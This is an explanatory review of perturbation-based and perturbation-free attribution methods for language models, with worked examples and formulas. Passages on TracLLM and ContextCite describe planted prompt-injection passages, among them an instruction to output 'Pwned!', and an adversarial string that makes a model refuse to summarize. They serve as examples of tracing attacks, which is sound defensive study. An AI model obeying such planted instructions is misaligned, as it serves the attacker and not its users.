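# Perturbation-based and perturbation-free attribution for large models: cost, faithfulness and agreement

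## What attribution asks and what separates the two families

Attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. With large language models, the task is usually to answer a question about a long document. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) looked for the sentences behind an answer about the weather in Antarctica, which the open model Llama-3-8B had drawn from a 98-sentence text. They deleted random selections of sentences and measured how probable the original answer remained after each deletion. Two sentences mattered. The probabilities fell into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent, and the effect of deleting both was roughly the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

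The sentences in this example are the *sources*: a source is any part of the input that receives a score, whether a token, a sentence, a passage or a whole document. The number that the method explains is the *target score*, usually the log-probability that the model gives to its original response. For a context $C$, a query $Q$ and a response made of tokens $r_1,\dots,r_T$, it is

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

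The target score for a single clause of the response includes only the terms for that clause's tokens. An attribution method gives each source an attribution score. An *ablation* removes or masks some of the sources and measures the target score again.

Attribution methods use two basic computations. A *forward pass* runs the model once from input to output. Because the response already exists, one forward pass over the document, the question and the response gives every term of the sum above. A *backward pass* follows a forward pass and works back through the same operations to compute the gradient of the target score, which is the rate at which the score would change under a tiny change in each input number.

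### Influence and support

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to generate it. A source can be either one without being the other. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, nothing in the document supports the answer, but the misread sentence caused it, and a person correcting the error needs to find that sentence. Conversely, a model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, give that answer, and cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal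 effect on it.

A model's own citations are weak evidence of which passages influenced its answer. Wallat and colleagues copied words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, ran the model again, and reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. That figure is hard to interpret because they ran no comparison without the planted words and counted only answers in which those words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that the words reappear in 60–74% of answers even when none are planted.

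Khan and Bhuyan added the missing control and still found the effect in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When they appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Citations moved this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web passages. The experiment shows that wording alone can move a citation, but not which passage the answer depended on. Finding that out requires removing passages and checking whether the answer changes, or looking inside the model.

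### The parts of a transformer that attribution uses

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe each layer as adding to a stream of vectors, one per position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is a *hidden state*.

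Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which transforms each position separately. The attention block contains several heads. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$; the weights are positive and sum to one. It also turns each hidden state $x_j$ into a *value vector* $v_j=x_jW_V$, and then adds to the stream at position $i$

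$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,v_j W_O ,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices learned in training. The attention weight sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the value vector sets what it takes, so a large weight on a very small value vector moves little. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into a number for every token in the vocabulary, a *logit*, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

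From the second layer onwards, the hidden state at position $j$ already contains information from earlier positions. This complicates attribution because an attention weight in a late layer identifies a position, but the information there may have come from text at an earlier one.

### Where the line runs

Perturbation-based methods run the model on altered versions of the input, and perturbation-free methods do not. The simplest perturbation-based method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, masks one source at a time and records the change in the target score. LIME runs the model on many copies of the input with sources removed at random, then fits a *surrogate model*, a simple and usually linear formula that predicts the target score from which sources are present. ContextCite applies the same idea to sentences of context. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a source's effect over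 all orders in which sources could be added. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues) extends LIME and SHAP to summaries and answers that draw on a supplied text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAGent as swapping each token for plausible alternatives instead of deleting it.

A perturbation-free method computes its scores from signals that the unaltered input produces. It may average attention weights over heads and layers, measure the size of the gradient at each token, or multiply the gradient by the embedding. Layer-wise relevance propagation uses special rules to pass a fixed amount of credit back through the network. *DePass* (2025) splits the hidden states into components and carries the components forward through the layers.

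The distinction matters because perturbation-based methods measure the effect of removing a source, while perturbation-free methods infer it. Each perturbation measurement requires another run of the model. It also requires a choice of how to remove the source, since deleting tokens, inserting a placeholder and substituting a word produce different inputs and can produce different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from such choices that no attribution method is free of assumptions. A plain gradient needs no substitute for the missing text, but it measures the response to a very small change, so reading it as the effect of removing a sentence is extrapolation.

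Several methods are hard to classify this way, especially integrated gradients. Ferrando and colleagues group it with the gradient methods because its scores come from gradients. But it averages those gradients over inputs along a straight line from a baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, to the real text. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, points out that this line passes through points that correspond to no real token. By the test above, integrated gradients runs the model on altered inputs. The usual classification is still convenient, but integrated gradients has the same problem with strange inputs as the perturbation methods, and it needs more compute as the number of points on the line grows.

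Other methods alter the model's internal signals without changing the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes a variant that intervenes on attention within a chosen block of the transformer. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another input. Both are perturbation methods because they run the model in a state that the original input did not produce. Attribution patching, the subject of *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), uses gradients to approximate the effect of activation patching. It multiplies the difference between the activations on the original and altered inputs by the gradient, so it needs the altered input but never runs the model with the activation swapped.

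*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to removing the distinction between the two families, because it estimates a perturbation effect mostly from the unperturbed prompt. Each token gets a weight that controls how far the attention mechanism suppresses it, from 0 (fully used) to 1 (switched off). The method computes derivatives with every weight at 0, which is the intact prompt, and extrapolates from there to the leave-one-out values. In the outline of the algorithm, tokens are switched off outright only for the few cases where the extrapolation is least certain.

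AT2, introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), is hard to classify because it uses perturbation only in training. It ablates random sets of sources on a collection of training examples and uses the results to learn how much to rely on each attention head. For any new response, it only combines attention weights that the model has already computed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines internal signals and second derivatives with a measurement of what the model loses when tokens are masked, and this masking makes it perturbation-based.

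### Two meanings of faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the output depended on. Under a predictive reading, the scores should predict how the target score changes when someone removes a source. Both papers by Cohen-Wang and his co-authors use this reading. Under a descriptive reading, the attribution should describe the computation that took place. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a closely related distinction for explanations in general. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal steps.

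Suppose a document states a date twice and the model copies it from the first mention. If that mention is deleted, the model copies the date from the second, so the probability of the answer hardly changes. The leave-one-out score near zero correctly predicts the effect of the deletion but describes the computation poorly, because the first mention did supply the date. An attention head may also carry information from a sentence into the residual stream, where a later layer cancels it. A full description of the computation includes that sentence, even though deleting it would not change the output.

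The split between perturbation and internal signals does not match the split between prediction and description. A gradient comes from inside the model, but it measures sensitivity and does not describe a sequence of steps. AT2 uses attention weights but fits them to predict ablations. Activation patching perturbs the model, usually to locate mechanisms. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), methods that explain a finished model's decisions typically aim for behavioural faithfulness. That is true of most of the attribution methods above, in both families.

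Even the predictive meaning has stricter and looser versions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions: the scores must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. By this definition, gradient methods fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second, but that is too sweeping as a general claim. A model trained on masked contexts would satisfy the second condition, and the error in a gradient's estimate of a removal's effect must be measured case by case. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as yes or no.

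### When output becomes input

A classifier makes one prediction from one input, whereas a language model makes a prediction for every token it generates, and each token then joins the input for the next. Nguyen illustrates the difficulty this creates for attribution with a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" make "noir" much easier to predict, since they fix the language and the grammar, but a reader who wants to know where the meaning came from expects "black". Each is the right answer to a different question. The same method applied to the same model can return either one, depending on whether it can assign scores to the generated words.

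Nguyen proposes that every attribution come with an Attribution Contract that states five things: the model score, what stays fixed, the output under explanation, the generative process, and the features eligible for a score. Omitting the contract can lead to what he calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a model invents a name in a summary, and a developer runs integrated gradients over the source document and the summary so far. Most of the credit goes to the preceding words of the summary, and the developer concludes from this that the document played no part. But the calculation showed only which tokens helped to predict the next one. To learn about the document, the developer should hold the summary so far fixed, score only the document's tokens, and use the log-probability of the invented name as the target.

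Nguyen measured how attribution changes with the choice of eligible tokens and target, using 120 short factual questions on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. When every token was eligible, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and chat-format markers the rest. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same. Changing the target from log-probability to probability, with everything else equal, gave a correlation of 0.47.

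These numbers come only from integrated gradients and should not be generalized to other methods. Leave-one-out would rank the prompt tokens identically in both comparisons, because removing a prompt token leaves the generated text in place either way, and a higher probability always has a higher logarithm. Integrated gradients is sensitive to these choices because each one changes the path or the weight of the points along it.

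An attribution method can also hold fixed a decision inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks. Integrated gradients scores should in principle add up to the difference in target score between the baseline and the real input. When Nguyen recomputed the routing at each of 200 points along the path between the two, the median discrepancy was 47% of that difference. When he fixed the routing to that of the real input, the discrepancy fell to 17%.

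Ablation methods can also miss influence that passes through earlier parts of the response. To score a later statement, ContextCite removes sentences from the document but keeps the response up to that point. If the response has already named a city, deleting the sentence that supplied the name will barely lower the probability of its second appearance. With models that write out long reasoning before they answer, much of the document's influence may pass through that reasoning. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry therefore also score parts of the reasoning as sources for the final answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph that includes influence among the generated tokens. When the test deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores, adding the graph improved on five base methods in all 40 comparisons. Nguyen warns against treating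 such a graph and ContextCite as rivals, because the graph gives scores to earlier generated text, while ContextCite scores only the context.

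## Masking parts of the input and re-running the model

A perturbation-based method needs rules for choosing which ablations to run and for turning the results into one score per source. Let $N$ be the full set of $n$ sources, and let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the sources in $S \subseteq N$ remain. There are $2^n$ such sets, more than a billion if the sources are the sentences of a 30-sentence text, so a method can measure $v(S)$ for only a small number of them.

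Different rules can give very different scores for the same model and text. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked whether Alice or Charlie is taller. Source 1 states that Alice is taller than Bob, and source 2 that Bob is taller than Charlie. Suppose source 3 is about something else. The answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" needs sources 1 and 2 together, so let $v(S)=1$ if $S$ contains both and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. Real target scores are not this clean, but these values let us work out every method by hand.

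### Removing or keeping one source at a time

Leave-one-out gives source $i$ the score

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Deleting either source 1 or source 2 prevents the model from giving the answer and lowers the target score by 1, while deleting source 3 changes nothing, so the attribution scores are 1, 1 and 0. These scores correctly predict the effect of deleting any single source, but they do not show that the answer needs both sources 1 and 2. Adding their scores predicts that deleting both would lower the target score by 2, when it actually lowers it by 1.

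The opposite approach is to give the model one source at a time and use $v(\{i\})$ as the score, which Wang and colleagues call single text contribution. Here all three scores are 0. This correctly reflects that no source is enough by itself, but it doesn't distinguish the two essential sources from the irrelevant one.

Leave-one-out fails in the reverse situation, when the context contains the same information twice. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the question is when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the date, and an attacker has planted a second passage that instructs the model to output the same date. The answer stays likely when either passage is deleted, because the other remains, so both get leave-one-out scores near zero. Each passage would get a high score if it were scored alone.

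### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Imagine starting with an empty context and adding the sources in some order. Each source gets credit for the change in target score at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

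where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before source $i$.

Three sources can be added in six orders. Source 1 raises the score from 0 to 1 only if source 2 is already there, which is true in three of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Source 2 also gets 1/2, and source 3 gets 0. These values add up to 1, the difference between the target score with all sources and with none. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, and proved that only one set of such numbers, the Shapley values, has certain desirable properties. They called their framework SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

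Long contexts have far too many source orders to try them all, so in practice people sample. They shuffle the sources, add them one by one, record each change in target score, and average each source's changes over several shuffles. A few shuffles can give a poor estimate. In the example, each shuffle gives all the credit to whichever of sources 1 and 2 comes later, so with five random shuffles there is a 1 in 16 chance that the same source comes later every time and the other gets a score of zero. Wang and colleagues used five shuffles for their Shapley baseline in tests on long documents, to keep its compute close to that of their own method.

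### Fitting a linear formula

Instead of assigning credit directly, a method can fit a surrogate model to the measurements. Write each set of sources as a vector $z$ with a 1 for every source present and a 0 for every source removed. A linear surrogate predicts the target score as $b+w\cdot z$, and the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ serve as the attribution scores. The fit chooses $w$ and the intercept $b$ to minimize

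$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(v(z)-b-w\cdot z\bigr)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the measured sets and $\pi(z)$ sets how much each one counts.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) made this approach popular with LIME, a method designed for classifiers. For each altered copy of a text, LIME randomly chooses how many words to keep and then which ones. It gives each copy $z$ a weight $\pi(z)=\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original text and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a fixed number of words with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those words by least squares.

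Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned from message headers, which its accuracy score did not reveal.

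In the three-source example, a fit that counts all eight subsets equally gives weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 and an intercept of −1/4. The formula predicts 3/4 when both essential sources are present, 1/4 when one is, and −1/4 when neither is. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, so the prediction is wrong by 1/4 on every subset. A linear formula cannot represent an output that requires both sources, and the weights alone do not show the error. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting a comparison of predictions with measurements alongside the explanation, which would reveal it.

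The choice of $\pi$ can change the weights even when the measurements are the same. If only the full text and the three versions with one source missing count, the fit gives 1, 1 and 0, which are the leave-one-out scores. Lundberg and Lee found the choice that makes the weights equal the Shapley values. In the notation of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, with $|z|$ for the number of sources present, it is

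$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the full and the empty context, so the formula must match both exactly. The resulting method is called Kernel SHAP. In the example, it gives each source the same weight as the equally weighted fit does. But if the answer needed three sources together, Kernel SHAP would give each source 1/3 and the equally weighted fit would give each 1/4.

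A useful comparison is the opposite situation, where either source 1 or source 2 is enough by itself, as in the *Andor* case.

| Method | Answer needs both 1 and 2 | Either 1 or 2 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Each source alone | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Linear fit, all subsets equal | 1/2, 1/2, 0 (intercept −1/4) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 (intercept 1/4) |

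Unlike the two simpler methods, Shapley values and linear weights identify the right two sources in both cases. But a score of 1/2 doesn't show whether deleting that source would destroy the answer or leave it unchanged, which leave-one-out measures directly. Finding out both which sources matter and how they combine therefore requires more than one kind of score.

### Random ablations and a sparse fit

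For a context of $d$ sentences, ContextCite works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ random ablation vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$. Each sentence has a one-half chance of staying in, independently of the others.
2. For each vector, delete the sentences marked 0 and compute the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to its original response.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, $y_k=\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$.
4. Fit a linear formula to the pairs $(z_k,y_k)$ with LASSO, and report the weights as attribution scores.

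The third step is there because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, while a linear formula can predict any number. The logit stretches the range to run from minus to plus infinity. The LASSO fit minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl(y_k-b-w\cdot z_k\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| ,$$

and Cohen-Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 throughout.

The second term in this formula penalises the size of the weights, which lets the method work with few ablations. For the 98 sentences of the text about Antarctica, ContextCite used only 32. Ordinary least squares would have 99 unknowns and only 32 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. The penalty favours solutions in which most weights are exactly zero, which is reasonable if a response depends on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting sentences one at a time from news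 articles and Wikipedia pages. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. Even long contexts usually had only a few relevant sentences.

Statistical theory supports the small number of runs. When $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter and an independent coin flip decides whether each sentence is removed, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k\log d$. A text of 980 sentences would therefore need about 50% more ablations than a text of 98 with the same number of relevant sentences. This result assumes that a linear formula describes the model well.

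Repeated information breaks that assumption. Suppose five sentences state the same fact, and any one of them is enough for the answer. On average, only one in 32 ablations removes all five and so shows that they matter. The penalty will tend to push all five weights towards zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a likely cause of failure, and recommend leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking the formula's predictions against them.

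ContextCite differs from LIME mainly in giving every random ablation the same weight, whereas LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original text. ContextCite therefore describes the model's behaviour when about half the context is missing. If sentences interact, the weight it gives a sentence can be quite different from the effect of deleting only that sentence from the full document.

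A test in the ContextCite paper shows why measuring an effect can be more informative than guessing its cause. The researchers inserted an optimized string of characters into Wikipedia articles to make the model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize them. In an article about Tupper Lake, New York, ContextCite put the most weight on a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, rather than on the string. This looked like a mistake until the researchers found that the model also refused without the string.

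### From sentences to words, and from text to a number

Scoring whole sentences doesn't show which words in them mattered, but scoring every word of a long document takes many more runs. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores coarse units first and splits only the important ones. In their summarization experiments, it scored whole sentences, scaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1, and selected at most three sentences with scores above a threshold, such as 1/3 in absolute value. It then used grammatical structure to divide those sentences into phrases of up to ten words, and scored the phrases and remaining sentences again. In one news summary, this located a phrase that the model had copied and identified "M54", the name of a road, as the source of the word "motorway". For question answering, MExGen split the single highest-scoring sentence into words.

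If the first round wrongly gives a sentence a low score, the words in that sentence never get scores of their own.

MExGen can use a different scoring method at each level: leave-one-out, L-SHAP or C-LIME. L-SHAP, a local version of the Shapley value, scores a unit by removing it together with up to two of its neighbours, chosen from the two units on either side, and averaging the effects. C-LIME fits a linear formula to about ten altered inputs per unit, each with at most three units removed. The inputs with one unit removed get the same total weight as those with two or those with three. The reported experiments used C-LIME without a sparsity penalty so that every unit received a rank.

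These restrictions keep the altered text close to the original, but they bring back the weakness of leave-one-out. If a document states a fact in its second sentence and again in its thirtieth, L-SHAP never removes both, so both sentences get scores near zero. C-LIME can remove both, but a random choice of three sentences out of 40 includes a given pair about once in 260 draws. ContextCite removes both in about one ablation out of four.

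MExGen also addresses the problem that many commercial models return only text. When probabilities are available, it uses the log-probability of the original response given the altered input, divided by the number of tokens in the response. When they are not, it has the model write a new response to the altered input and measures how similar that is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call such functions *scalarizers*. One that needs only text is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two responses. BERTScore matches the responses token by token, using embeddings that depend on context. BARTScore measures how probable the original response is under a separate model that receives the new response as input. Another scalarizer uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

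The choice of scalarizer affects how the sources are ranked. On news summaries by the small model DistilBart, rankings based on BERTScore had an average rank correlation of 0.75 with rankings from a scalarizer that works like BARTScore. On questions answered by Flan-T5-Large, the correlation was 0.83. Rankings based on log-probability differed noticeably from those based on any of the text-based measures. BERTScore came closest to log-probability on the summaries and tied for closest on the questions, so it is a sensible substitute, though not an equivalent one. Text-based scalarizers also miss some effects. If removing a sentence makes the answer less probable but the model still writes the same words, the score is zero.

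*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its scores on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The method needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model.

### Searching a long context

MExGen refines units that are already important. TracLLM uses a similar idea to find the $K$ most influential passages in a context that may contain hundreds. It repeatedly splits the context in half until there are more than $K$ groups of passages. It then scores each group as if it were a single source, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, and splits each of those in half. It repeats this until every remaining group is a single passage, and it never has to score more than $2K$ groups in any round.

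Suppose an attacker plants two passages in a context of eight. The second passage is a claim that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!", and the sixth is an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase. The model outputs "Pwned!". With $K=2$, TracLLM starts with four groups of two passages each. The first and third groups contain the planted passages. Because the model outputs "Pwned!" only when both are present, each of these groups gets a Shapley value of about 1/2, and the other groups get about 0. After the next split, the second and sixth passages get the top scores.

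The search depends on how the groups are scored. If TracLLM gave the model one group at a time, neither planted passage would produce the output alone, and the first round could discard both. With leave-one-out, if two copies of the same instruction were in different groups, removing one would leave the other to produce the output, so both groups could score low. Any scoring method can also fail when one passage in a group makes the output more likely and another makes it less likely, because their effects may cancel.

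Wang and colleagues prove that the search succeeds with Shapley values in the two situations in the table above, where the output needs either every passage in some set or any one of them. The proof assumes that $K$ is at least the size of that set, that the Shapley values are exact, and that the target score is 1 if the model produces the output and 0 otherwise. It does not cover mixed cases, such as when either of two pairs of passages is enough, or the errors from sampling a few shuffles.

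TracLLM makes two further changes to the scores. First, it averages only each passage's largest effects, for example the top 20%, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning has a large effect in some shuffles and none in others, and a full average dilutes that effect. In the three-source example, this raises the scores from 1/2, 1/2 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0. However, the scores no longer add up to the total effect, and a passage whose measured effects merely fluctuate around zero gets a positive score. Second, TracLLM runs the search with several scoring methods, including leave-one-out, single-source scoring and Shapley values, and gives each passage the highest of its scores, so a passage that one method misses can still score highly under another. When a model returns only text, TracLLM replaces the probability with BLEU, which measures word overlap between the new output and the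 original.

By the last round, TracLLM has discarded most of the context, so its final scores measure what a passage adds to a few other passages rather than to the full document.

### Turning attention down instead of deleting

All the methods so far change the text. AtMan, by Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, leaves the text as it is and weakens the attention that the model pays to one token. Before a transformer applies the softmax function, each attention head has a raw score $h_{k,j}$ for how much position $k$ should take from position $j$. To suppress token $i$, AtMan replaces the scores for that token with

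$$\tilde h_{k,i}=(1-f)\,h_{k,i}$$

in every head of every layer. Deiseroth and colleagues use $f=0.9$, which leaves a tenth of the original score. The attribution score of the token is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability of the response averaged over its tokens. AtMan is therefore a form of leave-one-out in which the token fades instead of disappearing.

The AtMan paper uses the example prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", which the model should complete with "fries". On the intact prompt, the cross-entropy of "fries" was 1.72, equivalent to a probability of about 18%. When AtMan suppressed each token in turn, "burgers" was the most influential, with a score of 14.2.

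However, the multiplication does not always reduce attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions with raw scores of 4 and 0. The first position receives 98% of the attention, and multiplying its score by 0.1 lowers this to 60%. If its raw score is −4 instead, the same multiplication raises its share from 2% to 40%. Deiseroth and colleagues found that the output generally became less dependent on the suppressed token in the models they tested, but the formula does not guarantee this.

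Like leave-one-out, AtMan has trouble with repeated information. The problem is worst in images, where an object such as a panda covers many patches and each patch is a token. AtMan therefore suppresses similar tokens together. It computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the embeddings of tokens $i$ and $j$, and when it suppresses token $i$, it also multiplies the scores of every token $j$ with $s_{ij}\ge 0.7$ by $1-f s_{ij}$. This suppresses an exact copy as much as token $i$ itself and less similar tokens less. The method can catch a repeated word, but it may miss a fact restated in different words because the individual tokens may not be similar enough.

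### What a measured effect means

Except for AtMan, which has to change the attention computation, these methods need only the probability of a given response or, with a text-based scalarizer, only the output. The same procedure therefore works on any architecture, including models that only their owners can inspect. The scores also have a definite meaning. A leave-one-out score of 2 on the log-probability scale means that removing that source made the response $e^2$, or about seven, times less probable, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement. A ContextCite weight is a less direct measurement because it comes from a fitted formula, but new ablations can still show whether the formula predicts correctly.

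A high score means that a source influenced the response, but the source may not support what the response says. In one of ContextCite's word-level examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about an American football game by saying there was no scoring in the third quarter. The highest-scoring word, at 14.1, came from a phrase about the scoreless third quarter. The second-highest, at 7.09, came from a phrase about the scoreless first quarter, which is irrelevant to the question. Perhaps the first-quarter phrase made the wording of the answer more likely, or the fit divided the credit between two similar phrases. Deleting only the first-quarter word and re-running the model would help to decide between these explanations.

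The size of an effect also depends on the scale of the target score. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, part of an open-source library for explaining models, offer leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP and both exact and sampled Shapley values, and let the user measure effects in log-probability (the default) or probability. This choice can affect whether two sources seem to work as a pair. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.9 with both sources, 0.09 with either one and 0.009 with neither. On the probability scale, a source adds 0.81 when the other is present and only 0.081 when it is not, so the answer appears to need both. On the log scale, each source adds 2.3 in either case, so the two sources look independent, leave-one-out and Shapley values agree exactly, and a linear formula fits without error.

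## Reading attribution from attention, gradients and hidden states

Perturbation-free methods compute one score per source from the attention weights, gradients and hidden states for the unaltered prompt. They don't measure how the output changes when a source is removed, so each relies on an assumption about how the recorded values relate to the output.

### Averaging attention weights

The simplest method scores the sources for one token of the response. It takes the attention weights at position $i$, from which the model predicts that token, and averages them over all $H$ heads and $L$ layers:

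$$s_j=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{(l,h)}_{i,j}.$$

For a longer response, the method averages again over the response tokens. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

This average treats attention weights as contributions and ignores the lengths of the value vectors. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two positions whose value vectors have lengths of 0.01 and 1. The contributions then have lengths of 0.009 and 0.1, so the second position contributes about eleven times as much as the first, despite having one-ninth of the weight. *HETA* cites Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) for a correction that multiplies each weight by the length of the transformed value vector.

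Such extreme cases are common because of *attention sinks*. The weights in a head must add up to one even when the text contains nothing useful to that head. Trained models often put the excess weight on the first token, which may be only a formatting marker, and give it a small value vector so that it adds little to the head's output. Averaged raw weights can therefore rank this token above the sentence that contains the answer. Excluding the first token from the ranking removes the worst errors, although other tokens can also act as sinks.

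Attention weights and the lengths of contributions are never negative, so neither shows whether a source made the response more or less likely. In a film review, "superb" and "too short" could get equal scores even though they push the predicted sentiment in opposite directions.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on several language tasks and found that the attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. For many inputs, they also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero and checked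 whether a classifier's decision changed. Ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted these effects better than ranking them by size.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's actual attention weights are not irrelevant just because other weights give the same output, especially if someone has to search for those alternatives separately for each input. When they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the alternative weights did worse on a diagnostic test.

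The networks in this dispute had a single attention layer, so the results do not transfer directly to a model with hundreds of heads that feed into one another, but they showed that a large attention weight is not evidence of influence without a further test. Later methods therefore combine the weights with the value vectors, follow attention through the layers or, like AT2, learn which heads to rely on.

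### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace the mixed information at each position back to the input tokens. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the information that stays at its position, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bigl(A^{(l)}+I\bigr),\qquad \hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}.$$

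Entry $(i,j)$ of the product adds up the weight of every path from token $j$ to position $i$.

In an example with three tokens and two layers, position 2 gives 0.8 of its first-layer attention to token 1 and 0.2 to itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In the second layer, position 3 gives 0.9 to position 2 and 0.1 to itself. Multiplying the attention matrices without the identity gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10, correctly tracing the information back to token 1. If we instead average each matrix with the identity before multiplying, the scores become 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55, reversing the order. The ranking can therefore depend on the weight of one half given to the identity, which is a convention.

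Rollout also handles attention sinks badly. In a language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so credit that reaches it never leaves. If every position sends half its attention to the first token, a quarter of the remaining credit moves there in each layer. After 32 layers, all but 0.01% of the credit is on the first token.

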